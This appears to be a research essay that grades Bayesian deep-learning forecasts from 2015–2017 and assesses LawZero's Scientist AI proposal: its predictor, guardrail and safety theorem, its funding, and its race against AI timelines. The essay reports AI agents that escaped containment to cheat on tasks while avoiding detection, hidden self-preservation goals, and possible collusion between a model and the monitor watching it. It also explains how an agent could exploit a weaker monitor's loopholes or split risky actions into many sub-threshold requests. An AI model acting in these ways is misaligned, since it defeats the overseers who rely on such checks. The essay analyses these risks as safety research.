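The Bayesian researchers did worse where they disagreed with LeCun, Bengio and Hinton about whether networks with a single setting of their weights would need to be replaced or supplemented. The critics made a similar mistake, but their views were not independent of the Bayesian researchers' views. Marcus and Ghahramani had co-founded the start-up Geometric Intelligence, and Lake and colleagues cited Ghahramani's review when they predicted important roles for probabilistic methods.

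LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also had the easier task, because they were predicting that a method already setting records would continue to succeed, while the Bayesian researchers were predicting a change of direction. The Bayesian researchers also look worse when they are compared only with the winners. A fairer comparison would include advocates of every approach competing in 2015, such as evolutionary algorithms. Few approaches can become central to a field, so most of those advocates would have been disappointed as well.

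### Studies of technology forecasts

The best-known study of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), covers predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, not which method will produce it. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predicted dates from a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without success showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

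That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert" recorded how each prediction was reached, for example by intuition or from a model. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them, the groups differed.

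| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People working directly on general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Optimism about their own projects could explain this, but people who expect early success may also be more likely to choose such work. The data are sparse, and the optimists may still prove right, since many of the dates have yet to pass and progress since 2020 has been much faster than most people expected.

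Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to expect poor judgement that does not depend on the faulty column. Experts improve when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI decades ahead gets no such feedback. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a follow-up study of five such predictions, found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

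Forecasts about computing in general have a better record. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast 100 innovations for the rest of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that eight reviewers judged fewer than half to have appeared in time. In computing and communication, though, about 80% of the forecasts were correct, because hardware was already visibly getting cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to do so.

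Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so the study does not support the claim that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic. Kott et al., in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, judged the accuracy of a set of 1990s forecasts for 2020 to be "quite high", though it varied widely between types of technology.

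These hit rates need careful interpretation. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found only a few systematic studies, including these three, and reported that all shared serious limitations. A hit rate also depends on how bold the forecasts were. Ghahramani's prediction about compression was almost certain to come true on its weak reading, but a simple tally would count it the same as a surprising forecast that came true.

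The 80% hit rate for computing also comes mostly from predictions about what computers would do. The Bayesian forecasts were about how computers would do it, which is harder to predict because several methods may lead to the same ability. The five forecasts by LeCun and colleagues show the difference, since all of them held on the loose reading but only one held without changes on the strict reading.

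### Forecasting tournaments on AI

Tournaments avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same precise questions and recording probabilities. One of the largest, in 2022, had 169 participants, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of these were about AI, and the participants had given low probabilities to what happened.

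| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

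The same advances in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. Both groups still clearly underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

Forecasters erred in the other direction on climate technology, overestimating its progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median domain expert 0.60 million, which is 60 times too high. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

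Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The medians of many forecasts were much more accurate than individual forecasts, but they did not beat the trend rule either. The success of LeCun, Bengio and Hinton therefore looks less like unusual foresight, since much of what they predicted continued a trend that had begun in 2012.

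Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast from a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on public attention to AI.

### Underestimating AI and overestimating one method

Someone can expect too little from AI as a whole and too much from a favourite method, because AI can advance through other approaches even if that one fails.

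Suppose ten independent approaches each have a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If an advocate of one approach gives it a 30% chance and each of the other nine only 1%, those estimates imply a 36% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.7 × 0.99⁹). The advocate has overestimated the favoured approach threefold but underestimated the overall chance of a breakthrough by nearly half.

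The two errors can also have the same cause. Advocates of a new method tend to compare it with what competing methods can do today, but it has to beat what they will do by the time it is ready. Ghahramani's 2017 list of deep learning's limitations was fair at the time, but ordinary networks then improved faster than almost anyone expected. A forecaster who underestimated that progress would also have overestimated how much was left for Bayesian methods to improve.

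## What the proponents of Scientist AI predict

In 2015, Yoshua Bengio, LeCun and Hinton correctly expected ordinary neural networks to keep improving. Bengio now predicts that an AI system built on approximate Bayesian inference can be safe, capable and ready fairly soon. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build this system, called Scientist AI. Its papers so far contain a design and a mathematical safety argument, but no results from a trained version.

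### A predictor that explains what people say

At the core of the design is a neural network, the predictor, that takes a statement and some context and gives the probability that the statement is true. If the statement is y and the context is x, Bengio and colleagues want this number, Q(y|x), to be close to the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y|x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is a fixed set of n training records, and P₀ is a prior over causal models, meaning programs that describe how each fact about the world depends on others. The prior gives shorter programs higher probability. If each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, an explanation that takes 10 more bits than another starts out about 1,000 times less probable, and must assign the data about 1,000 times more probability to end up equally probable.

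Before training, LawZero would mark almost every sentence in the data as something that somebody said. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a record that the society made this claim in 2025. That record is true even though the claim is false. LawZero would label only measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements as facts. Bengio said in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that engineers could choose the label for a whole database at once, so nobody would have to check sentences one by one.

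Whenever someone in the data claims X, training has to include "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation for the claim. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of working, and its maker has a 90% chance of announcing that it works if it does and a 60% chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the announcement raises the chance that the drug works only to 39%. If a thousand websites copy the announcement, the chance should stay at 39%, because the copies add no evidence. Suppose an independent trial then reports success. If the trial had an 80% chance of doing so if the drug works and a 10% chance if it doesn't, the chance that the drug works rises to 84%.

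Bengio contrasted Scientist AI with language models, which learn what people would write. When Wiblin pointed out that these models rarely repeat conspiracy theories, Bengio agreed, but said they do pick up biases that most people share. He also agreed that current models probably represent the truth internally. He claims the advantage of Scientist AI is that people could ask for its beliefs directly, using the format reserved for facts.

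A second trained model, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help to answer a question. The predictor estimates how probable each one is, samples which of them are true, and answers the question given that sample. Averaging over K samples gives

Q(y|x) ≈ (1/K) Σ Q(y | x, z_k)

where z_k is one sampled explanation. This has the same form as the Bayesian average over a network's weights, but explanations take the place of weights. The network itself has a single setting of its weights.

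In this design, "X is true" may not keep its intended meaning. Proofs and program outputs can teach the network the format for facts, but in politics or psychology nearly all the data are things people said. The network might learn that "X is true" means "most experts would say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that one real fact explains many records at once, including translations, measurements and contradictory claims, so the intended meaning should compress the data best. They treat this as an assumption to test. When Wiblin raised a similar worry, Bengio said such failures would show up as probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be a safe way to fail, but it requires the network to detect that it does not understand the question.

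### The guardrail and the safety theorem

Under the Scientist AI proposal, developers must never reward the predictor for what happens after they publish its answers. If a forecast of a bank run can cause one, a system rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to start bank runs. Scientist AI would instead learn only from records that existed before training began. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance and argue that a system trained this way has no incentive to steer events.

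The system's other protection is a guardrail, which uses the same predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail blocks the answer when

logit(p_release) − logit(p_withhold) ≥ α

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and people choose the threshold α. With α at 0.7, the guardrail would block almost anything that doubled the odds of harm. It would stop an answer that raised a risk from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by ten. It would allow one that raised a risk from 50% to 51%, even though this adds slightly more risk in absolute terms. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice. To check another company's AI agent, the guardrail would ask the same kind of question about each action the agent proposed.

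Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks that fit the target about equally well, measured at the level of fit where that share is largest. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The proponents argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If a random predictor has a 1% chance of making each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of making all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

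The theorem does not assume independence, and real mistakes may well not be independent. If a single blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, the chance could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that R should count such cases too, but nobody can compute R or C directly in practice, and they argue only informally that both are small.

The theorem also does not show whether anyone can build an accurate predictor. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough computation, the predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all questions people ask it. They list efficient approximation of the posterior as future work, and they give requirements for the training objective and data labelling but no finished version of either. The strong reading of the 2015 forecasts failed because of a similar difficulty in approximating posteriors at scale.

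### Forecasts and their dates

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with 12 colleagues, predicted three main uses for Scientist AI. The most ambitious was as a research tool to help people build superintelligent AI more safely.

Bengio gave a more specific timeline in April 2026, when he told Wiblin that his plan was "not something that's going to take a decade" and that he thought "we can do it pretty quickly" with the right resources. He said a small guardrail could come soon, but an agent with similar safety guarantees "might take more years than months". Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

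| Date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Scientist AI could help to build superintelligent AI more safely | Untested |
| April 2026 | Development will take much less than a decade, given resources | Open |
| April 2026 | A rough guardrail will come before the conditions of the theory are met | Open |
| April 2026 | LawZero will have hundreds of millions of dollars "pretty soon" | Held, as a commitment of up to C$300 million |
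| April 2026 | Scientist AI could be more capable than current models | Untested |
| July 2026 | Accuracy and safety will not trade off against each other | Untested |
| November 2026 | LawZero will demonstrate working products in 2027 | Open |

Bengio gave two main reasons to expect Scientist AI to be more capable. First, current models can write reasoning that sounds convincing but does not support their answers, whereas Scientist AI would have to break an argument into statements whose probabilities are consistent with each other. Second, it would learn causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. A model that has learned why a bridge stands up should make better predictions about an unfamiliar bridge than a model trained only on which bridges fell.

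Wiblin was sceptical because he thought companies would surely invest in a method that made their models more capable. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand his approach, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small changes to their existing methods. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, so that part of his answer no longer applies.

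LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the July paper, forecasts "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", on the grounds that the honesty that makes the predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. The paper supports the narrower claim that moving closer to the posterior should improve both. It does not compare Scientist AI's accuracy with that of a language model trained with the same resources.

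### Planned experiments and money

LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch on the relabelled data. They would compare each model's honesty and capability with those of an ordinary open model of the same size trained on the same data. This is the cleaner test because the two models would differ mainly in training method. But small models can't show whether the method works at the scale of leading systems.

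In the other experiment, researchers would continue training a larger existing model with the Scientist AI objective. Bengio hopes that deception will fall as this fine-tuning continues while capability stays the same. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training from scratch, but the guarantees require training from scratch, so success would provide only empirical evidence.

LawZero has already had trouble measuring capability. Bengio reported that most open models lose points on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. If a fine-tuned Scientist AI scored lower, it might have lost real ability or only its close fit to the tests. Fine-tuning a second copy of the original model for just as long on ordinary text would help distinguish these explanations.

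Neither experiment has produced published results so far. The July paper reports no experiments, and none of the three papers that LawZero describes on its research page reports a trained Scientist AI. One of the three reports experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but it doesn't show whether Scientist AI works.

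LawZero had raised about US$35 million from donors by April 2026, according to Bengio, who was negotiating with governments for much more. In September, Canada and Germany announced support of up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), or about US$216 million according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio considers such sums enough for a proof of concept. A full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions, and he hopes that good early results will persuade companies or governments to pay for it.

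### The same claims, a decade apart

The case for Scientist AI closely resembles the case that Bayesian researchers made between 2015 and 2017.

| Claim | 2015 to 2017 | Scientist AI, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation is principled | Ghahramani: rational beliefs must obey the rules of probability | Bengio and colleagues: the posterior is an honest answer, because only the prior and the data determine it |
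| An approximation will be good enough | Ghahramani: new methods can handle millions of data points. Gal: dropout already approximates the posterior | Bengio and colleagues: errors shrink with more computation, and a safety margin can cover the rest |
| The extra cost is modest | Gal: existing networks give uncertainty estimates "for free" | Bengio: the cost should not differ much from that of an ordinary model |
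| Capability may improve | Wang and Yeung: graphical models add the ability to think | Bengio: structured explanations improve reasoning and help with unfamiliar situations |
| Safety requires it | Kendall: safe autonomous vehicles need Bayesian deep learning | Bengio: he sees no better path, and companies are only patching unsafe systems |

The safety arguments also use accidents in similar ways. The Cambridge researchers began from the car crash of May 2016. In September 2026 Bengio pointed to a breach of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that July. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* also described agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. These incidents are good evidence that current systems need better safeguards, but neither they nor the 2016 crash shows that a Bayesian safeguard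 would have worked.

Bengio was more careful in claiming that Scientist AI was needed than Kendall was about Bayesian deep learning. He told Wiblin that he had no guarantee that the companies' methods would fail, and he argued for trying several approaches because even a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable. Bengio's claim could therefore survive the success of another safeguard, whereas a safe car without Bayesian deep learning would prove Kendall wrong.

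Bengio based his claim about computation on training, which would use the same networks and optimisation methods as today. Answering questions could take much more computation. Suppose the system averages over 20 explanations with 5 statements each. It needs 120 probabilities, 100 for the statements and 20 for the answer. If the guardrail repeats this calculation for the risk of releasing the answer and again for the risk of withholding it, the total is 360. This may be practical, since language models that reason in writing also take many steps to answer a question, but LawZero has not published any measurements.

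### What has changed since 2015

The most important difference is that the posterior covers statements and explanations instead of weights, so nobody has to store or run many versions of a huge network. This also avoids an objection from the Dagstuhl seminar, that nobody has beliefs about a network's millionth weight, because people do have beliefs about statements such as "this drug works".

However, the number of possible explanations is also enormous, so the quality of an average over 20 of them depends on which ones the Explainer suggests. If it never suggests that a trial was fraudulent, for example, the average may leave that possibility out. Researchers can't check the result directly, because nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a question about politics. They could test the method in small invented worlds with known answers, as Filbry and colleagues did with their protein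 experiment.

Scientist AI would also reuse existing data, network designs and training methods, whereas most Bayesian methods of the 2010s needed their own algorithms. LawZero could therefore benefit from most of the companies' technical progress, such as better ways to give models long-term memory. Gal's earlier method also allowed reuse, since it worked with networks that engineers had already trained, but few companies seem to have adopted it.

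The third difference is that a guardrail can be useful without being as capable as the best models. Ghahramani predicted that probabilistic modelling would have a central role, whereas LawZero can start by adding a guardrail to other companies' systems. Bengio said a guardrail needs less computation because its job is more specialised.

Bengio described a weak point in this argument later in the interview. If a monitor is less capable than the agent it watches, the agent may find a loophole. He said that "the scenario of a completely adversarial case is hopeless", because every network makes some mistakes. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. But the first guardrail is meant to watch agents like Claude and Gemini, according to Be Giant, and LawZero does not train those agents.

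Bengio's other defence is to have the guardrail estimate its own error and refuse when the error is large. If the highest acceptable risk is 1% and the guardrail's estimates are within 0.4 percentage points of the posterior, it can safely approve anything it rates below 0.6%. But Bengio and colleagues assume small errors only on nearly all questions, and an agent looking for a loophole would search for the exceptions. They also leave measuring these errors to future work. A smaller guardrail may still be useful for catching careless or unsophisticated misbehaviour.

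LawZero has also said more clearly than the earlier forecasters what would count against its claims. Bengio and colleagues claim that dangerous predictors are rare. They propose searching for them among trained predictors, and accept that finding many with a similar quality of fit would refute the claim. They also suggest testing whether a predictor treats "X is true" differently from "someone said X", and whether its answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated.

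### Whether it can arrive in time

Wiblin raised the objection that companies might say Scientist AI is nice in theory but "there's no time". Marius Hobbhahn raised a similar objection to Bayesian neural networks in 2022.

Wiblin also explained why most technical safety researchers work on improving current systems instead. If the chance of disaster is 50% and simple repairs could reduce it to 10%, the repairs would remove 40 percentage points of risk, while a perfect method would then remove only the last 10. Bengio answered that people should pursue both, since developing Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what companies spend. His answer works well for money from governments that might not have funded repairs, but less well for skilled researchers, who can't do both jobs at once.

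Bengio's main reply to the objection about time is that LawZero can help even if it does not finish. He wants a plan that gives an "anytime answer", in which an early version is useful and more time brings stronger guarantees. The first version would be a rough guardrail, and the mathematics probably would not apply to it. If companies added it to their existing monitors, it would reduce the risk somewhat and give LawZero more time to develop a safe agent.

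An early guardrail could be useful as an independent check. Wiblin noted that Anthropic had used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and a model trained differently might be less likely to share Mythos's faults or collude with it. But the quickest way to build the guardrail is to fine-tune an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. Bengio blames that imitation for some of the hidden goals in current systems, such as self-preservation. He would start from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which would remove that source of hidden goals but not imitation.

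Companies would also have to use the early guardrail for it to buy time. Bengio thinks they are more likely to adopt an addition to their systems than a new way of training them. When Wiblin asked whether companies moving so fast would notice even very good results, Bengio said they could, but "they might not pay attention".

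## How much to discount predictions about Scientist AI

Companies could ignore Scientist AI even if it works, as Bengio admits. Something similar happened to several Bayesian methods of the 2010s, which is a reason to be less confident in his forecasts. The discount should be moderate for the guardrail and large for a full alternative to today's AI agents. In both cases, the date when AI becomes dangerous affects the odds about as much as the discount does.

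### The grades

| Claim | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ghahramani: substantial advances by May 2025 | Failed | Held |
| Ghahramani: a central role as AI grows more powerful | Failed | Held |
| Ghahramani: advances in compression | Failed | Held |
| Ghahramani: probabilistic programming could be revolutionary | Failed in AI, held in parts of science | Held |
| Ghahramani: Bayesian optimisation is best for expensive functions | Held for costly experiments, failed for the largest networks | Held |
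| Ghahramani: AI systems for data science | Held in a changed form | Held |
| Ghahramani: personalisation requires a model of each person | Failed for recommendations, held for some drug doses | Held |
| Ghahramani: safety-critical systems need trustworthy confidence levels | No grade | No grade |
| Gal: many deep learning systems already perform approximate inference | Failed | Held in 2016, but not for today's language models |
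| Kendall: safe autonomous vehicles need Bayesian deep learning | No grade | Held for predicting other road users |
| McAllister and colleagues: every driving component should use it | No grade | Held for predicting other road users |
| Zhu and colleagues: Bayesian methods guard against overfitting | Failed | Held |
| Wang and Yeung: thinking calls for graphical models | Failed | Held |
| Wang and Yeung: Bayesian neural networks will scale | Failed | Held |
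| DARPA: non-experts will build applications | Failed | Held |

The strong reading of Ghahramani's forecast of substantial advances failed because the decade's largest advances came from networks that use a single setting of their weights. The claim about thinking failed because language models now reason in writing without a graphical model inside them.

No claim held outright on the strong reading. Eight failed, three had mixed results, one held in a changed form and three have no grade. Nearly all of them held on the weak reading, but that does not help Scientist AI, which needs good probabilities for rival explanations. Ordinary language models already satisfy the weak reading, and Bengio wants to replace them because he thinks that is not enough.

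### Laplace's rule and correlated claims

Laplace's rule, which gave the Bayesian prediction for the coin, also gives a rough estimate from a track record. After k successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Twelve claims have a grade on the strong reading. If none of them counts as a success, the rule gives 1/14, or 7%. If the four doubtful cases (three mixed results and one changed form) count as successes, it gives 5/14, or 36%, which is five times as high.

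The rule also assumes that the claims are independent given the underlying success rate, and these are not. Eight of the twelve came from Ghahramani or Gal, who had worked together and promoted overlapping methods. Several also failed because ordinary networks improved faster than expected. The twelve claims therefore provide less evidence than twelve independent ones would.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If any two outcomes have correlation ρ, then n outcomes carry about as much information about the average as

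n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the twelve claims are worth only 1.8. Putting 1.8 into Laplace's rule, again with no successes, gives 26%.

| Correlation between claims | Equivalent number of independent claims | Laplace's estimate with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

Twelve outcomes are too few to measure the correlation, but it probably isn't low, because the authors and methods were closely linked.

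The useful result is how much the record lowers the starting figure. At a correlation of 0.5, it cuts that figure roughly in half, though even this assumes Scientist AI is another case of the same kind. None of these percentages is the probability that Scientist AI will succeed, because Laplace's rule starts at 50% before any evidence, which is far too high for a claim that one method will become central to AI.

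### Working, adoption and timing

To matter, Scientist AI has to work and be adopted soon enough. The record from the 2010s is mainly evidence about adoption. For instance, leaving dropout on worked well for the retina photographs, but few companies seem to have adopted the method.

The record is less useful for judging whether Scientist AI would work, because most of the experiments concerned posteriors over weights. It provides almost no evidence about timing, since few of the claims had a deadline.

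Keeping the three questions separate prevents double counting. Suppose someone gives Scientist AI a 50% chance of working, a 50% chance of being adopted if it works, and a 50% chance of arriving in time if both happen, for an overall chance of 12.5%. If the record justifies halving only the chance of adoption, the overall chance falls to 6.3%. Halving all three would reduce it to 1.6%, a quarter of that, with no evidence for the extra pessimism.

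### A race between two waiting times

A simple model of timing treats Scientist AI and dangerous agentic capability as two events, each with an exponential waiting time. This means that the chance of the event in the next month stays the same however long people have already waited. If the mean waits are S years for Scientist AI and D years for dangerous capability, the events occur at rates of 1/S and 1/D. Scientist AI's chance of coming first is its share of the combined rate:

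P(Scientist AI first) = (1/S) / (1/S + 1/D) = D / (S + D)

If both mean waits are 3 years, Scientist AI comes first with probability 1/2. If its mean wait is 9 years instead, the probability falls to 3/12, or 1/4. If it also has only an even chance of ever working, the probability falls to 1/8. These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Mean wait for dangerous capability | Scientist AI takes 1 year | Scientist AI takes 3 years | Scientist AI takes 9 years |
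|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 years | 91% | 77% | 53% |

With an even chance of ever working, every figure halves.

AI-assisted research might speed up both sides. If it halves both expected waits, from 3 years to 1.5, the chance that Scientist AI comes first stays at 1/2, because only the ratio of the waits matters. But some steps may not get faster, such as testing a guardrail with a customer or negotiating a contract. Suppose these steps add a fixed year to Scientist AI's exponential wait. Its chance of coming first is then 36% with 3-year waits, and 26% if both waits are halved but the fixed year is not. A general speedup therefore hurts the side with more steps that AI can't shorten, and a safeguard that other companies have to approve probably has more of them.

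AI may also speed up LawZero's competitors more than it speeds up LawZero. A leading company can use its newest models before outsiders can. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that having an untrusted AI system design the next generation was the "most crazy, dangerous bet". If LawZero avoids doing this in its own work, it will get less help from AI than its competitors do.

A pause on agentic systems alone would improve Scientist AI's odds of arriving first. If companies stopped developing more capable agents for two years while LawZero continued, Scientist AI would have a 49% chance of arriving during the pause, assuming 3-year waits for both. If it didn't, the odds would be even afterward, so its total chance of arriving first would be 74%, up from 50%. With a 9-year wait for Scientist AI, the pause would raise its chance from 25% to 40%. In this model, a pause on all large-scale AI training, including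 Scientist AI's, would leave those chances at 50% and 25%.

The model is crude. Real projects accumulate progress, so their chance of finishing rises over time. The two waits are also linked, since better network designs would shorten both.

### When dangerous capability might arrive

Most current estimates of this wait depend on how much AI is speeding up its own development. The most direct evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to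 AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica notes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

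AI can speed up research without yet having dangerous capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's findings to forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the exponential model, that range corresponds to mean waits of 1.1 to 2.6 years.

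Their methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher that were more than a year apart. A version of their main model fitted to METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, while extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also wrote that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

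These forecasts have changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. At that point, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, which corresponds to a mean wait of 3.4 years. Less than three months later, he and his co-authors all thought one was likely in 2027, which implies a mean wait of no more than about 1.7 years.

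That revision alone lowers Scientist AI's chance of coming first from 53% to 36% if it takes 3 years, and from 27% to 16% if it takes 9 years. The effect is nearly as large as halving the chance of adoption, even though nothing about Scientist AI changed in those three months.

The group has also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, which later data raised to about 75%. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven speed-up in November 2026 was five months ahead of that scenario. Anyone using these dates should therefore also test much later ones.

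The discount also depends on which event counts as the deadline. Mowshowitz distinguishes four: the arrival of a capability, its effects on the world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover by AI. These could be months or years apart. He reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. A guardrail would be most useful before companies hand AI research over to AI, while a full alternative would have to arrive before human decisions stop mattering, which may be later.

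### Reasons for a larger discount

Scientist AI's proponents make much the same claims as the Bayesian researchers did. This resemblance is weaker evidence against Scientist AI than it looks, because advocates of successful methods often make such claims too. Suppose advocates make them for 90% of methods that fail and 80% of methods that succeed. Hearing the claims would then lower a method's estimated chance of success only from 50% to 47%.

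A better reason to discount these predictions is that Scientist AI depends on approximate inference. Bengio's training objective is lowest when the predictor matches the posterior exactly, but that does not guarantee that training will get close. Bengio and colleagues state their accuracy claims for the limit of unlimited data and computation, and leave corrections for finite amounts outside the paper's scope. They also note that the error rate need not fall steadily as that limit is approached. Bayesian deep learning had trouble with the same step, since the approximations that were practical to compute gave disappointing results even though the ideal was clear.

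Even a perfect approximation of the posterior might not make Scientist AI safe. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the posterior, and they acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior itself accounts for the relevant dangers. Izmailov's sampled networks illustrate the risk, since an unsuitable prior made them do badly on corrupted photographs. Scientist AI has a different prior, but no published experiment has tested whether it handles unfamiliar situations better.

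The guardrail also has to control risks that accumulate. Suppose it blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.7 or more, and an agent requests ten answers that each raise them by 0.6. The guardrail approves all ten. If their effects add up, the log-odds rise by 6, which multiplies the odds by about 400 and raises a 0.01% risk to about 4%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

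LawZero also has far less money than its competitors. Wiblin contrasted its funds with competitors that have $100 billion, and the C$300 million that Canada and Germany have since announced is about 0.2% of that. But lack of money does not explain the earlier failures well. Ghahramani worked at Uber and then Google, and both could have paid for large Bayesian models if they had expected them to be worthwhile. The funding gap should therefore count as an extra reason to expect delay, mostly for the full alternative. Wiblin suggested, and Bengio agreed, that a monitor as capable as the system it watches would roughly double the computation needed for training.

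Finally, Hobbhahn observed in 2022 that Bayesian versions of new methods usually arrived years late. This delay matters more when the field moves faster. If progress is now twice as fast, a method two years behind misses as much progress as one four years behind used to.

### Reasons for a smaller discount

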